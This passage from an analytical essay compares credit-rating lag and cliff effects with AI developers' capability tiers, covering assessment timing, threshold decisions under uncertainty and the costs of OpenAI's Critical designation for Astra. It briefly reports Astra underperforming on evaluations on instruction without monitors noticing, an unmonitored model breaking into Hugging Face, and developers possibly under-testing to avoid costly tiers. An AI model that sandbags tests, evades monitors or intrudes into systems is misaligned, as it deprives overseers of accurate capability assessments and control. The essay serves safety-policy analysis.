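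In a more recent case, S&P rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB-plus both three years and one year before it defaulted in March 2023. Rising interest rates had been reducing the value of its bonds throughout 2022, so its risk had plainly grown while its grade stayed the same. The bank failed in a depositor run that took about two days, too fast for any scale with committees and notches to track.

Such failures are rare. Only a little over 0.5 percent of the defaulted companies in S&P's records still held an investment grade when they defaulted. The median company that later defaulted was rated B-plus seven years before default, B-minus nine months before and CCC one month before. Some of that late drop would appear even with perfect grades, so not all of it is evidence of lag. About 5 percent of B-minus companies default within a year. In hindsight, each of them was rated B-minus not long before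 it defaulted, but the agency had no way to tell in advance which companies they would be.

### Why many users want slow grades

The agencies defend slow-moving grades by saying that users ask for stability. In 2002, after Enron, Moody's considered making its grades more responsive and consulted investors, companies and financial authorities. Moody's repeatedly heard that they valued stable grades and did not want grades to follow market prices, and it dropped the idea. However, a survey of finance professionals that year suggested otherwise.

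Both answers could be sincere. A trader who wants to know today's risk can look at a swap spread and has little use for a grade that repeats it. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds has to sell any bond that falls below that grade. If the grade then recovers, the fund has paid for two trades and gained nothing. If risk wanders as in the four-step example, this would happen after most downgrades on a scale that updated immediately. Borrowers, who pay for the ratings, have similar reasons to prefer steady grades.

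In *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in Credit Rating Properties*, Cheng and Neamtiu (2009) tested whether rating agencies could become faster without making their grades more erratic. They compared ratings before and after mid-2002, when Congress, in response to Enron and other scandals, ordered regulators to study the agencies. Grades became more timely after the pressure began, without becoming less accurate or more volatile. Cheng and Neamtiu conclude that the agencies had not been making their best effort before. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a calmer economy or fewer fraudulent accounts, but it suggests that the agencies chose some of the lag and didn't need all of it to keep grades stable.

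An agency's role also seems to affect how quickly its grades change. Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006), in *Differential Properties in the Ratings of Certified Versus Non-certified Bond-rating Agencies*, compared Moody's with Egan-Jones, a small agency that was paid by investors and whose grades had no official standing in American regulation at the time. Egan-Jones tended to change its ratings before Moody's did. That fits the idea that an agency becomes cautious when laws and contracts depend on its grades, while one that sells investment advice has to be early. But the two agencies differed in who paid them as well as in their official standing, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

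The defense of slow grades applies poorly to AI. A borrower's recovery can make an early downgrade unnecessary, but a model's capability seldom falls, so an early move to a higher tier is unlikely to become unnecessary in the same way. If a developer later has to reverse the move, the reason will usually be a faulty test or a changed definition. Those are good reasons to measure carefully but much weaker reasons to wait. No one has studied this for AI tiers, and the argument rests only on the difference in how the two kinds of risk behave.

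### How an outsider can recognize a sticky scale

Someone outside an agency cannot watch its committee hesitate. The studies above do suggest several signs that are visible from outside:

- **Recent history predicts the next change.** Among borrowers with the same grade, those that arrived from above are likelier to fall again.
- **Reversals are rare.** On a prompt scale, many changes would soon be undone, because a borrower that has just crossed a boundary is still close to it.
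- **Gaps open before changes and remain after them.** A continuous estimate drifts a long way from the published grade, the grade moves, and some of the gap is still there.
- **Other measures move first.** Prices, or the grades of an agency with a different role, change before the official grade does, and the change itself surprises nobody.
- **Timeliness improves under criticism.** If grades become faster after a scandal with no loss of accuracy, they could have been faster before it.

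No single sign is enough to show that rating agencies are reluctant to change ratings, since lasting trouble can produce momentum in ratings and investors can panic. But together the signs are hard to explain without that reluctance.

Only some of these signs can be used on AI tiers. Nearly all movement is upward, so consecutive rises and a lack of reversals would be expected whether the scale updates promptly or slowly. There are also far too few changes to estimate a migration matrix. Comparing the tier with a continuous measure is more promising. An outsider can plot a developer's published test scores across models and see how far they climb while the tier stays the same. Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold would have failed such a check in August 2026, but outsiders could not run it then because the company had withheld its estimate.

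The wording a developer uses about a tier can also change before the tier does. If a developer writes that a model is clearly below a threshold, later that it has become difficult to rule out that the model has crossed it, and later still that the judgment is partly subjective, the evidence is shifting even though the tier hasn't changed. If the developer also published the dates when a test first passed its indicative threshold and when the tier changed, anyone could measure the lag and, after a few models, see whether it was growing.

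## Deciding when to reassess a model and change its tier

AI developers have moved models into higher tiers only a handful of times, and the main public steps fit in a short table:

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
| Mid-2025 | Google | Reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level |
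| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, its first model in that tier |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Releases Astra |
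| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Tells investors that it has met its threshold for accelerated AI research |

Nobody can test this record for stickiness the way credit researchers test theirs. Five rows record moves past a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, and no developer has publicly reversed one. By the formula for clean records, five moves without a reversal are compatible with a reversal rate as high as 45 percent. Even a low rate would be weak evidence of stickiness, because capability mostly rises. The table also has no row for a model that should have changed tier but didn't, which is the kind of error a sticky scale produces. The most likely missing case is Anthropic's research threshold in August 2026, when one indicator was about 1.97 against a threshold of 2.

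The dates are better evidence about speed. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. A developer that tested every six months would have had one or at most two chances in that time to detect the change in advance.

Astra's dates are unusually precise. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the evening of August 6, based on results from the previous few days, and published it the next day. The 25 days from notice to designation include OpenAI's deliberation but not the part of the lag before the notice.

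### How far capability moves between assessments

If capability doubles every d months, then between two assessments m months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(m/d)

With d = 4 and m = 6, that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The formula describes a developer's best model at each date, not a single finished model.

The formula requires a unit of capability. A common one is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Cotra (2026) estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so the doubling time d is about 6.5 months.

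Progress has probably sped up since then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index does not measure time horizons, but if they sped up by the same factor, d would now be about 3.4 months. Four months is therefore a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though it may be a little too long.

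| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | In 3 months | In 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8.0 times |

When growth speeds up, a testing interval that was adequate becomes too long. A developer that tested every six months when the doubling time d was 6.5 months would have to test every 3.7 months when d is 4 months to keep growth between assessments at 1.9 times.

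Estimates from recent pairs of models are too noisy to settle the value of d. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 was exact, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

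The long-run trend in time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months (d = 4), that equals almost five months of progress. An analyst can therefore know the pace of progress well and still be wrong by months about when a developer's models crossed a fixed threshold.

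### Where the delay comes from

The schedule of assessments is the most visible source of lag. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time, the average wait for the next assessment is half the interval. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

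Extending the interval between assessments from three months to six involved a trade-off, because a hurried test that understates a model's ability also causes lag. The extension adds a month and a half to the average wait, and in that time capability grows by 17 percent if it doubles every 6.5 months and by 30 percent if it doubles every 4. The extension is worthwhile only if the extra time lets testers find at least that much ability they would otherwise have missed. This was plausible in 2024 but is harder to defend now. Anthropic's current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, and a May 2026 revision refined how the company updates its assessment of individual models between reports.

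METR's standard evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which should take a day. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up the model, restart failed runs and check for cheating. METR also skips some models because it lacks capacity.

Larger studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological uplift and found the results ambiguous, has noted this problem. Outside reviews also lag. The August Risk Report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review of it appeared 113 days later, on November 5. At d = 4, the best models would have become 1.9 times as capable in that time.

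A study of an old model can still be useful after a more capable one is released, depending on the result. If a trial finds that the old model helps novices a great deal, its more capable successor probably does too, and the developer can act at once. If the trial finds that the old model doesn't help them, the result applies only to that model and weaker ones. A developer should therefore set an expiry date for any study it uses to keep a model in a lower tier.

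Internal use can begin before an assessment has finished. OpenAI staff were already working with Astra when the August results came in, so OpenAI had work to pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, added later, that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic's August report also has a section on review before internal deployment, and it covers unreleased models. A test just before release would come after months of internal use. For thresholds about automated research, the start of internal use matters more than the release date, because the acceleration would happen in the developer's own laboratory.

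### The zone of ambiguity

Testing a model more often doesn't help much if the results can't show whether it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it was substantially unsure whether they had crossed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick to run, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because making a weapon also involves work that no written test covers.

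A test stops being informative once models score near the top. METR warns that its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's interpretation of the report, published on ai.rud.is. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still judged the threshold unmet but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

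When developers have no useful tests left, they rely on judgment, which is easier to get wrong. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release, which was evidence Anthropic could not have had when it made its decision.

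METR asked Anthropic for indicators that would move earlier. One candidate is how much faster researchers work with AI. Cotra estimates that researchers' effective speed would have to rise roughly four- to ninefold to double the pace of capability progress, and perhaps tenfold to sustain that pace. If so, researchers' productivity should rise well before the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits the estimate but is the kind of self-report that METR had just criticized.

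More access doesn't necessarily clear up the ambiguity. METR saw extensive private data in the autumn and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

OpenAI got clearer evidence with Astra, because successful attacks on real software are hard to dispute. Since Astra had probably seen parts of the public benchmark in training, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Developers can't safely run a comparable test in biology, so the zone of ambiguity there may be wider and last longer.

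A low score may also become weaker evidence of low capability in future. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this without being instructed to during capability tests. Still, if a model might be hiding ability, a result just below a threshold is a poor reason to keep it in the lower tier.

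### When to move a model up despite doubt

A developer in this position has to choose a tier before it knows the answer. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer moves the model up and it has not crossed, the unnecessary safeguards cost C_false. If the developer leaves it where it is and it has crossed, the missing safeguards cost C_miss. The expected costs are

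moving up: (1 − p) × C_false

staying put: p × C_miss

Moving up is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranged, the rule is to move the model up when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The table below also shows how early the rule acts when the measurement error has a standard deviation of one doubling and d is four months:

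| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Move up when p exceeds | Months before the central estimate reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.3 |

The ratio would be 20 if, for example, unnecessary safeguards cost the developer and its users $10 million a month and a miss had an expected cost of $200 million a month. This would be the case if a model past the threshold without those safeguards had a one in 500 chance each month of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. If the chance is really one in 5,000, the ratio drops to 2 and the cutoff rises to 33 percent. Nobody knows that chance well, so the formula can't settle the matter by itself. But to use it, a developer that waits for near certainty has to state what it believes about the costs.

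The uncertainty in a real estimate can be wide enough to trigger the rule even when the best estimate is far below the threshold. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, the estimate for Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would be less than a third of it. But if the upper half of that estimate's interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 8 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 40 hours. At a ratio of 20, that chance is high enough that Opus 4.6 should move up a tier.

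The rule also gives a clear answer for Anthropic's acceleration threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies about a 40 percent chance that the true value is above 2. At those odds, waiting makes sense only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. If the lower estimate has the same error, the chance of a true value above 2 is still about 10 percent. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and METR guesses that it accounts for about 80 percent.

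Waiting for one more test can be sensible, but only if the test is quick. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the model is above the threshold, and that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit a week and a miss a loss of 20. Over a three-week test, the expected loss is 9 units if the model stays in its current tier and 2.55 if it moves up. If installing the safeguards also takes a one-off 5 units, wasted if the model turns out to be below the threshold, the expected loss from moving up rises to 6.8, still less than 9. For a one-week test, though, the expected loss is 5.1 from moving up and only 3 from staying, so the developer should wait for the result. In August, OpenAI provisionally tightened its controls and then tested for several weeks.

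Safeguards added after a false alarm in AI can still be useful for a later model, a mitigating factor that false downgrades in credit lack. If a developer's best model is at half the threshold and capability doubles every four months, a successor will need the same safeguards in about four months, so most of the early investment keeps its value. This argument is weaker for a small, cheap model that stays on sale for years without a stronger successor, because its users would bear the extra restrictions the whole time.

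Moving a model up a tier as a precaution also makes the label less informative. A model moved up because it has a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold has a 95 percent chance of being below it. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case". When developers announce a model's tier, they should therefore say whether they have established the capability or only failed to rule it out.

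Developers can sometimes add a higher tier's safeguard without changing the model's tier. When it became difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its older threshold for AI research, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This reduces the harm if the tier is wrong, but readers who follow only the tiers will miss the change.

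### How Anthropic met a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met by either a doubled pace of progress or a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and the words "or expect" turned out to be decisive.

Observation alone would be slow, because a trend takes time to appear in the data. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight, and an analyst measures it over the previous 12 months. After t months, the measured pace is

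1 + t/12

times the old one. That is 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six, and 2 only after a full year. A shorter window would respond sooner, but it would contain fewer models and more noise. Benchmarks add a further delay, since a new model's scores reflect research that its developers did months before.

The change in Anthropic's position shows in the documents it prepared for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, with that of two amendments. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had occurred in the past, and in the amended prospectus it said it might meet the threshold imminently.

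On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The August report, published 88 days earlier, had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

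The steps from "less than" to "may imminently" to "met" look a little like the partial adjustments rating agencies make, though only eight days separated the last two. Companies can be sued over misleading prospectuses, which may have encouraged Anthropic to update the wording in its prospectus quickly. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page at the time, so a reader who followed only the safety documents would have missed Anthropic's most important tier change to date.

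In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This can be true even though it seems to contradict the filing, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Credit agencies make a similar distinction when they rate a company separately from its individual bonds. AI frameworks that combine a threshold for models with one for a developer's pace would be clearer if developers reported the two separately.

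Whether Anthropic moved late depends on which date counts. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. On this evidence, the probability of a crossing by July was below 50 percent but far above a 4.8 percent cutoff, so under the cost rule Anthropic should have acted in August even if its factual judgment was right.

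Acting on expected capabilities reduces lag, but expectations are harder to check. Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them, because Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping competitors. A developer can make a forecast checkable by giving a number and a date, such as the score it expects its best model to reach by June. It could leave the forecast with an outside evaluator and release it after that date.

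Anthropic did not immediately list new measures after the determination, saying it was still assessing the data and the implications. Its policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. Later in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and evaluators embedded in the companies.

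### Early warnings compared with watch status

When S&P puts a rating on watch, it normally aims to decide within 90 days whether to change it. The swap market's response to Moody's reviews showed that such a notice can matter more than the downgrade that follows.

AI developers' public warnings have taken different forms. OpenAI's notice about Astra gave a reason and came with immediate controls, but no deadline. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" warning appeared among the risk factors in a prospectus, without new controls or a deadline. Google instead sets its alert thresholds a margin below the critical level.

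The size of such a margin follows from the growth formula. If assessments are m months apart and the developer needs s months to finish testing and prepare safeguards, the alert should go off at a level no higher than

threshold / 2^((m + s)/d)

With m = 6, s = 2 and d = 4, the alert should be set at a quarter of the threshold. Monthly tests would allow it to be set later, at about 60 percent. With six-monthly tests, the developer's best models will be on alert for about eight months before they cross the threshold, long enough for staff to stop paying attention. Monthly tests cut that to three months.

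Anthropic's early policy had this kind of margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms). In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not use its methods to predict confidently across a gap that large. An alert level needs the same kind of validation as the threshold. A developer can check it afterward by recording when each model family set off the alert and how many months later it crossed the threshold.

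A 90-day watch period would be too long for AI. If capability doubles every four months, the best models become about 1.7 times as capable in 90 days, compared with 1.2 times in 30 days. OpenAI settled Astra's tier in 25 days, so a month appears feasible, at least for cybersecurity. Laboratory studies in biology take longer, but the developer doesn't have to wait for them if it can apply the safeguards provisionally and remove them when the results come in.

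A useful watch notice for an AI model would give the date, the capability in question, the evidence that prompted the notice and a deadline for resolving the review. The developer would apply the higher tier's safeguards at once unless a decisive test was only days away. Rating agencies can extend an unresolved review. An AI developer should instead move the model to the higher tier when the deadline passes, because if the evidence is still unclear after a month of testing, the probability that the model has the capability will rarely have fallen below a cutoff of a few percent.

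## Cliff effects when safeguards depend on a tier

When a model moves up a tier, its developer faces delays, needs more computing power and loses customers. If all of these burdens begin at one boundary, a small difference in a test result determines whether the developer bears all of them or none. Credit researchers have studied such cliff effects closely, mainly at the investment-grade line.

### How a downgrade can cause a default

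A cliff effect starts when crossing a boundary has consequences. Borrowers just above the boundary try to stay there, and investors who hold their bonds get ready to sell. In credit, the downgrade itself sometimes makes the borrower riskier, because lenders charge it more or demand their money back.

Suppose a company's cash next year is equally likely to be any amount from 50 to 150. It will owe 60 if it has a high grade and 80 if it has a low one, and it will default if it can't pay. An agency gives the high grade to companies with less than a 20 percent chance of default. Then the company loses a customer, and every possible amount of cash falls by 11:

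| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default with the high grade | 10% | 21% |
| Chance of default with the low grade | 30% | 41% |

Before the loss, either grade would have been accurate. With a high grade, the debt is cheap and the chance of default is 10 percent. A low grade would make the debt expensive and raise that chance to 30 percent. After the loss, only the low grade is accurate, so the chance of default jumps from 10 to 41 percent. The downgrade accounts for 20 of those 31 percentage points.

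Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, analyzed a fuller version in which the company's owners choose when to stop paying its debt. A lower grade raises the company's interest, which makes the owners stop paying sooner and so justifies the grade. An agency that cares only about accuracy could therefore give either lenient or harsh grades and be correct. In Manso's main numerical example, bankruptcy destroys about 10 percent of the value of the company's assets under harsh grades and almost nothing under lenient ones. Manso concludes that an agency should also care whether the borrower survives, and that a small continuing fee from the borrower would give it a reason to. This is an unusual argument for having issuers pay for their own ratings, and it holds only if the fee is too small to buy a better grade.

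Rating triggers are contract terms that take effect when a grade falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5 percent of companies said they had them. Days after Enron collapsed, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its grades: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." By 2004 it accepted that a grade could reflect them. Moody's began asking whether a company would survive if its triggers took effect. Manso points out that a company could fail this test and still deserve its current grade, since it might be safe as long as nobody downgraded it.

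Triggers may also affect the agencies' judgment. Manso cites a 2010 study by Kraft, which found that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose debt contracts contain triggers. Severe consequences can therefore make a label less accurate, even when the assessor doesn't bear them.

### Forced selling by insurers

American insurers own about a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, and capital rules make bonds rated below investment grade much more expensive for them to hold. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, followed 1,179 bonds that lost their investment-grade rating between 2001 and 2005. They compared these with bonds that were also downgraded after bad news, but only as far as BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade.

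In the week of the downgrade, insurers' net sales were almost three times as large for the bonds that crossed the line. After adjustment for movements in interest rates, credit spreads and share prices, the price of the median bond that crossed was down about 10 percent around the time of the downgrade, but only about 2 percent twenty weeks later. The comparison bonds fell by 3.5 to 4 percent and stayed there. Bad news should cause a lasting fall, so a fall that mostly reverses suggests that sellers accepted prices below what the bonds were worth.

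The insurers with the least spare capital were the most likely to sell. Bonds held mainly by these insurers fell by more than 14 percent in the first five weeks, while those held mainly by stronger insurers fell by less than 8 percent. In a 2011 revision, Ellul and colleagues added that the price effects appear larger when the insurance industry is in trouble and other buyers are short of money. A cliff effect is therefore likely to do the most damage when many borrowers cross the threshold at the same time.

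Ambrose, Cai and Helwege agree that insurers sell these bonds much faster under regulatory pressure, but they dispute how much the selling lowers prices. They looked at companies whose share prices hardly reacted to the downgrade, so traders had little reason to think the insurers knew something bad. They found that the selling had almost no effect on these companies' bond prices. The forced selling is well established, but its effect on prices probably depends on whether buyers can tell why insurers are selling.

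*The Bond Pricing Implications of Rating-Based Capital Requirements* (Nikolova, 2021) found that some insurers avoid the problem by buying few investment-grade bonds rated close to the boundary, and that those bonds earn higher returns as a result. The pattern did not exist before the capital rules took effect in 1993, which is good evidence that the rules caused it and that a boundary can raise interest costs even for borrowers that never cross it.

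### Borrowers near a boundary

A company near a boundary between grades can improve its rating prospects by borrowing less. Kisgen (2006), in *Credit ratings and capital structure*, found that companies close to an upgrade or a downgrade issue less debt relative to shares than companies in the middle of a grade. Ordinary theories of corporate finance don't predict this, because a company's risk changes smoothly as it borrows, so being near a boundary should make no difference unless the grade itself matters.

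Companies also rely less on debt after a downgrade. *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) found that their net borrowing relative to share issues was lower in the following year by 1.5 to 2 percent of assets. Companies that had just lost investment grade were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt. Upgrades had no such effect, so companies seem to try harder to regain a lost rating than to take on the extra debt that a better one allows.

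A change in a company's business can affect both its borrowing and its grade. Kisgen (2018), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, deals with this by studying several changes Moody's made in 2006 to how it adjusts the debt in a company's accounts before grading the company. The companies were no riskier than before, but those most affected by the changes altered their borrowing and investment in 2007. The effects were largest near the investment-grade line and where contracts contained triggers.

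*Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* confirms that companies at the edge of a rating change tend to use less debt. But Kemper and Rao (2013), in *Credit watch and capital structure*, found that companies facing a possible downgrade issued more debt relative to shares, and concluded that ratings are "probably a secondary determinant" of how companies raise money. Perhaps companies that expect a downgrade borrow before it happens, in which case the boundary still affects behavior but increases borrowing instead of reducing it.

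A company can also try to change its bond's rating category without changing its debts. Large American bond issues nearly always have grades from Moody's and S&P, and some issuers pay Fitch for a third. Under the usual rule, investors and regulators take the lower of two grades or the middle of three. If S&P puts a bond just above the investment-grade line and Moody's puts it just below, the bond counts as below investment grade. A grade from Fitch above the line would make it investment grade, while one below the line would leave its category unchanged, so the issuer risks only the fee.

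In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) found that Fitch's grade mattered to investors almost only when Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line. In those cases, a Fitch grade above the line left the bond's yield 0.4 percentage points lower than a grade below it, or $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. Elsewhere on the scale, adding a Fitch grade had no clear effect on yields. Fitch's grades also added nothing to those of Moody's and S&P in predicting default, and they were especially generous near the line.

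An AI developer could get a similar advantage from its rule for combining tests. Suppose a model enters the upper tier only if it passes every test, and a model that belongs there has a 90 percent chance of passing each one. With four independent tests, that model has a 66 percent chance of entering the tier. A fifth test lowers the chance to 59 percent. Adding tests looks more careful, but under this rule it can only reduce the number of models that enter the upper tier.

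### AIG in 2008 and the downgrades of 2020

The insurance company AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities under contracts that required it to hand over more collateral if its own grade fell. On September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers failed, S&P cut AIG's grade by three notches, and Moody's and Fitch cut it by two. AIG was still at least three notches above the bottom of investment grade, but the triggers in its contracts were higher on the scale. It estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice for collateral and payments on terminated contracts. It couldn't raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

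AIG's problems began before the downgrades. The company had already posted billions in collateral as the mortgage securities lost value, and it was losing cash in a separate business that lent out securities. The downgrades then set off the triggers, and AIG immediately owed cash it did not have, on a day when almost nobody was lending.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve stepped in before the damage spread. The pandemic brought a wave of downgrades, and Ford was among the companies that lost investment grade. On March 23 the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, at first only investment-grade ones. On April 9 it included companies that had been investment grade on March 22 and had since fallen no lower than BB-minus, so losing investment grade after March 22 did not by itself disqualify a company. Ford sold $8 billion of bonds later that month, at high interest rates.

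The Federal Reserve bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, so its announcements probably did more than its purchases. The effect of the rule for newly downgraded companies is impossible to isolate, because the Fed had also cut interest rates and Congress was spending heavily. Still, temporarily changing the consequences of crossing the line, without moving the line, seems to have been enough to keep the market open.

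No institution plays this role for AI developers. The nearest equivalent would be a government helping a developer meet a tier's requirements, for example by lending it security specialists, when a model crosses a threshold sooner than planned.

### What the Critical tier cost OpenAI

In Manso's model, a downgrade makes a borrower more likely to default, whereas a higher tier in AI brings safeguards that should make an AI model less dangerous. A higher tier could still increase risk in some cases. News that a model is Critical might attract thieves, and limits on access can keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. But nothing in AI resembles the spiral in which a lower grade leads to default. Manso's preference for lenient grades therefore does not carry over to AI, where a lenient tier would leave out needed safeguards.

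The costs of crossing a boundary do carry over. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented example, though the company was responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the same time, and only some of the costs came from the tier:

| Cost | What prompted it | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models | The break-in | Two weeks |
| Monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools | The break-in and rising capability, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20% extra on the monitored computing power |
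| Monitoring of everything else Astra does with tools | The possible Critical tier | From August 7 |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The possible Critical tier | A significant amount still on hold on August 18 |
| Delay to the largest training run | Both | Restarted on August 28 |
| Limited access and interrupted tasks for users | Mainly the Critical tier | From release |

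Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pausing it is expensive because later models depend on it. OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a dollar figure or said when it would otherwise have released Astra. It released Astra 27 days after the public notice, so the delay after that notice was at most 27 days.

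Monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, so the monitors use one sixth of the combined total and a smaller share of all the company's computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this share by describing it as a fifth of the machine. Monitoring also takes staff time. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

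OpenAI warned that its checks may also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

The break-in also showed the danger of having too little protection below a boundary. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, as the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. That boundary was not one of the framework's tiers, but it had the same weakness, because a mistake about which side a model was on removed a whole layer of protection.

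OpenAI's competitors did not have to face these burdens just because Astra had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. That may be true, but it also means a developer entering a higher tier has to expect its rivals to keep working.

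### How developers respond to a costly tier

A developer that wants to avoid these costs has several options. It could test a model less thoroughly, so that the score stays low. It could decide that unclear evidence falls short of the threshold, or redefine the threshold. It could also accept the tier but drop the requirements. Economic theory predicts all of these, but only some have happened in public, and the reasons are often unclear:

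| Response | What has happened | Was cost the reason? |
|---|---|---|
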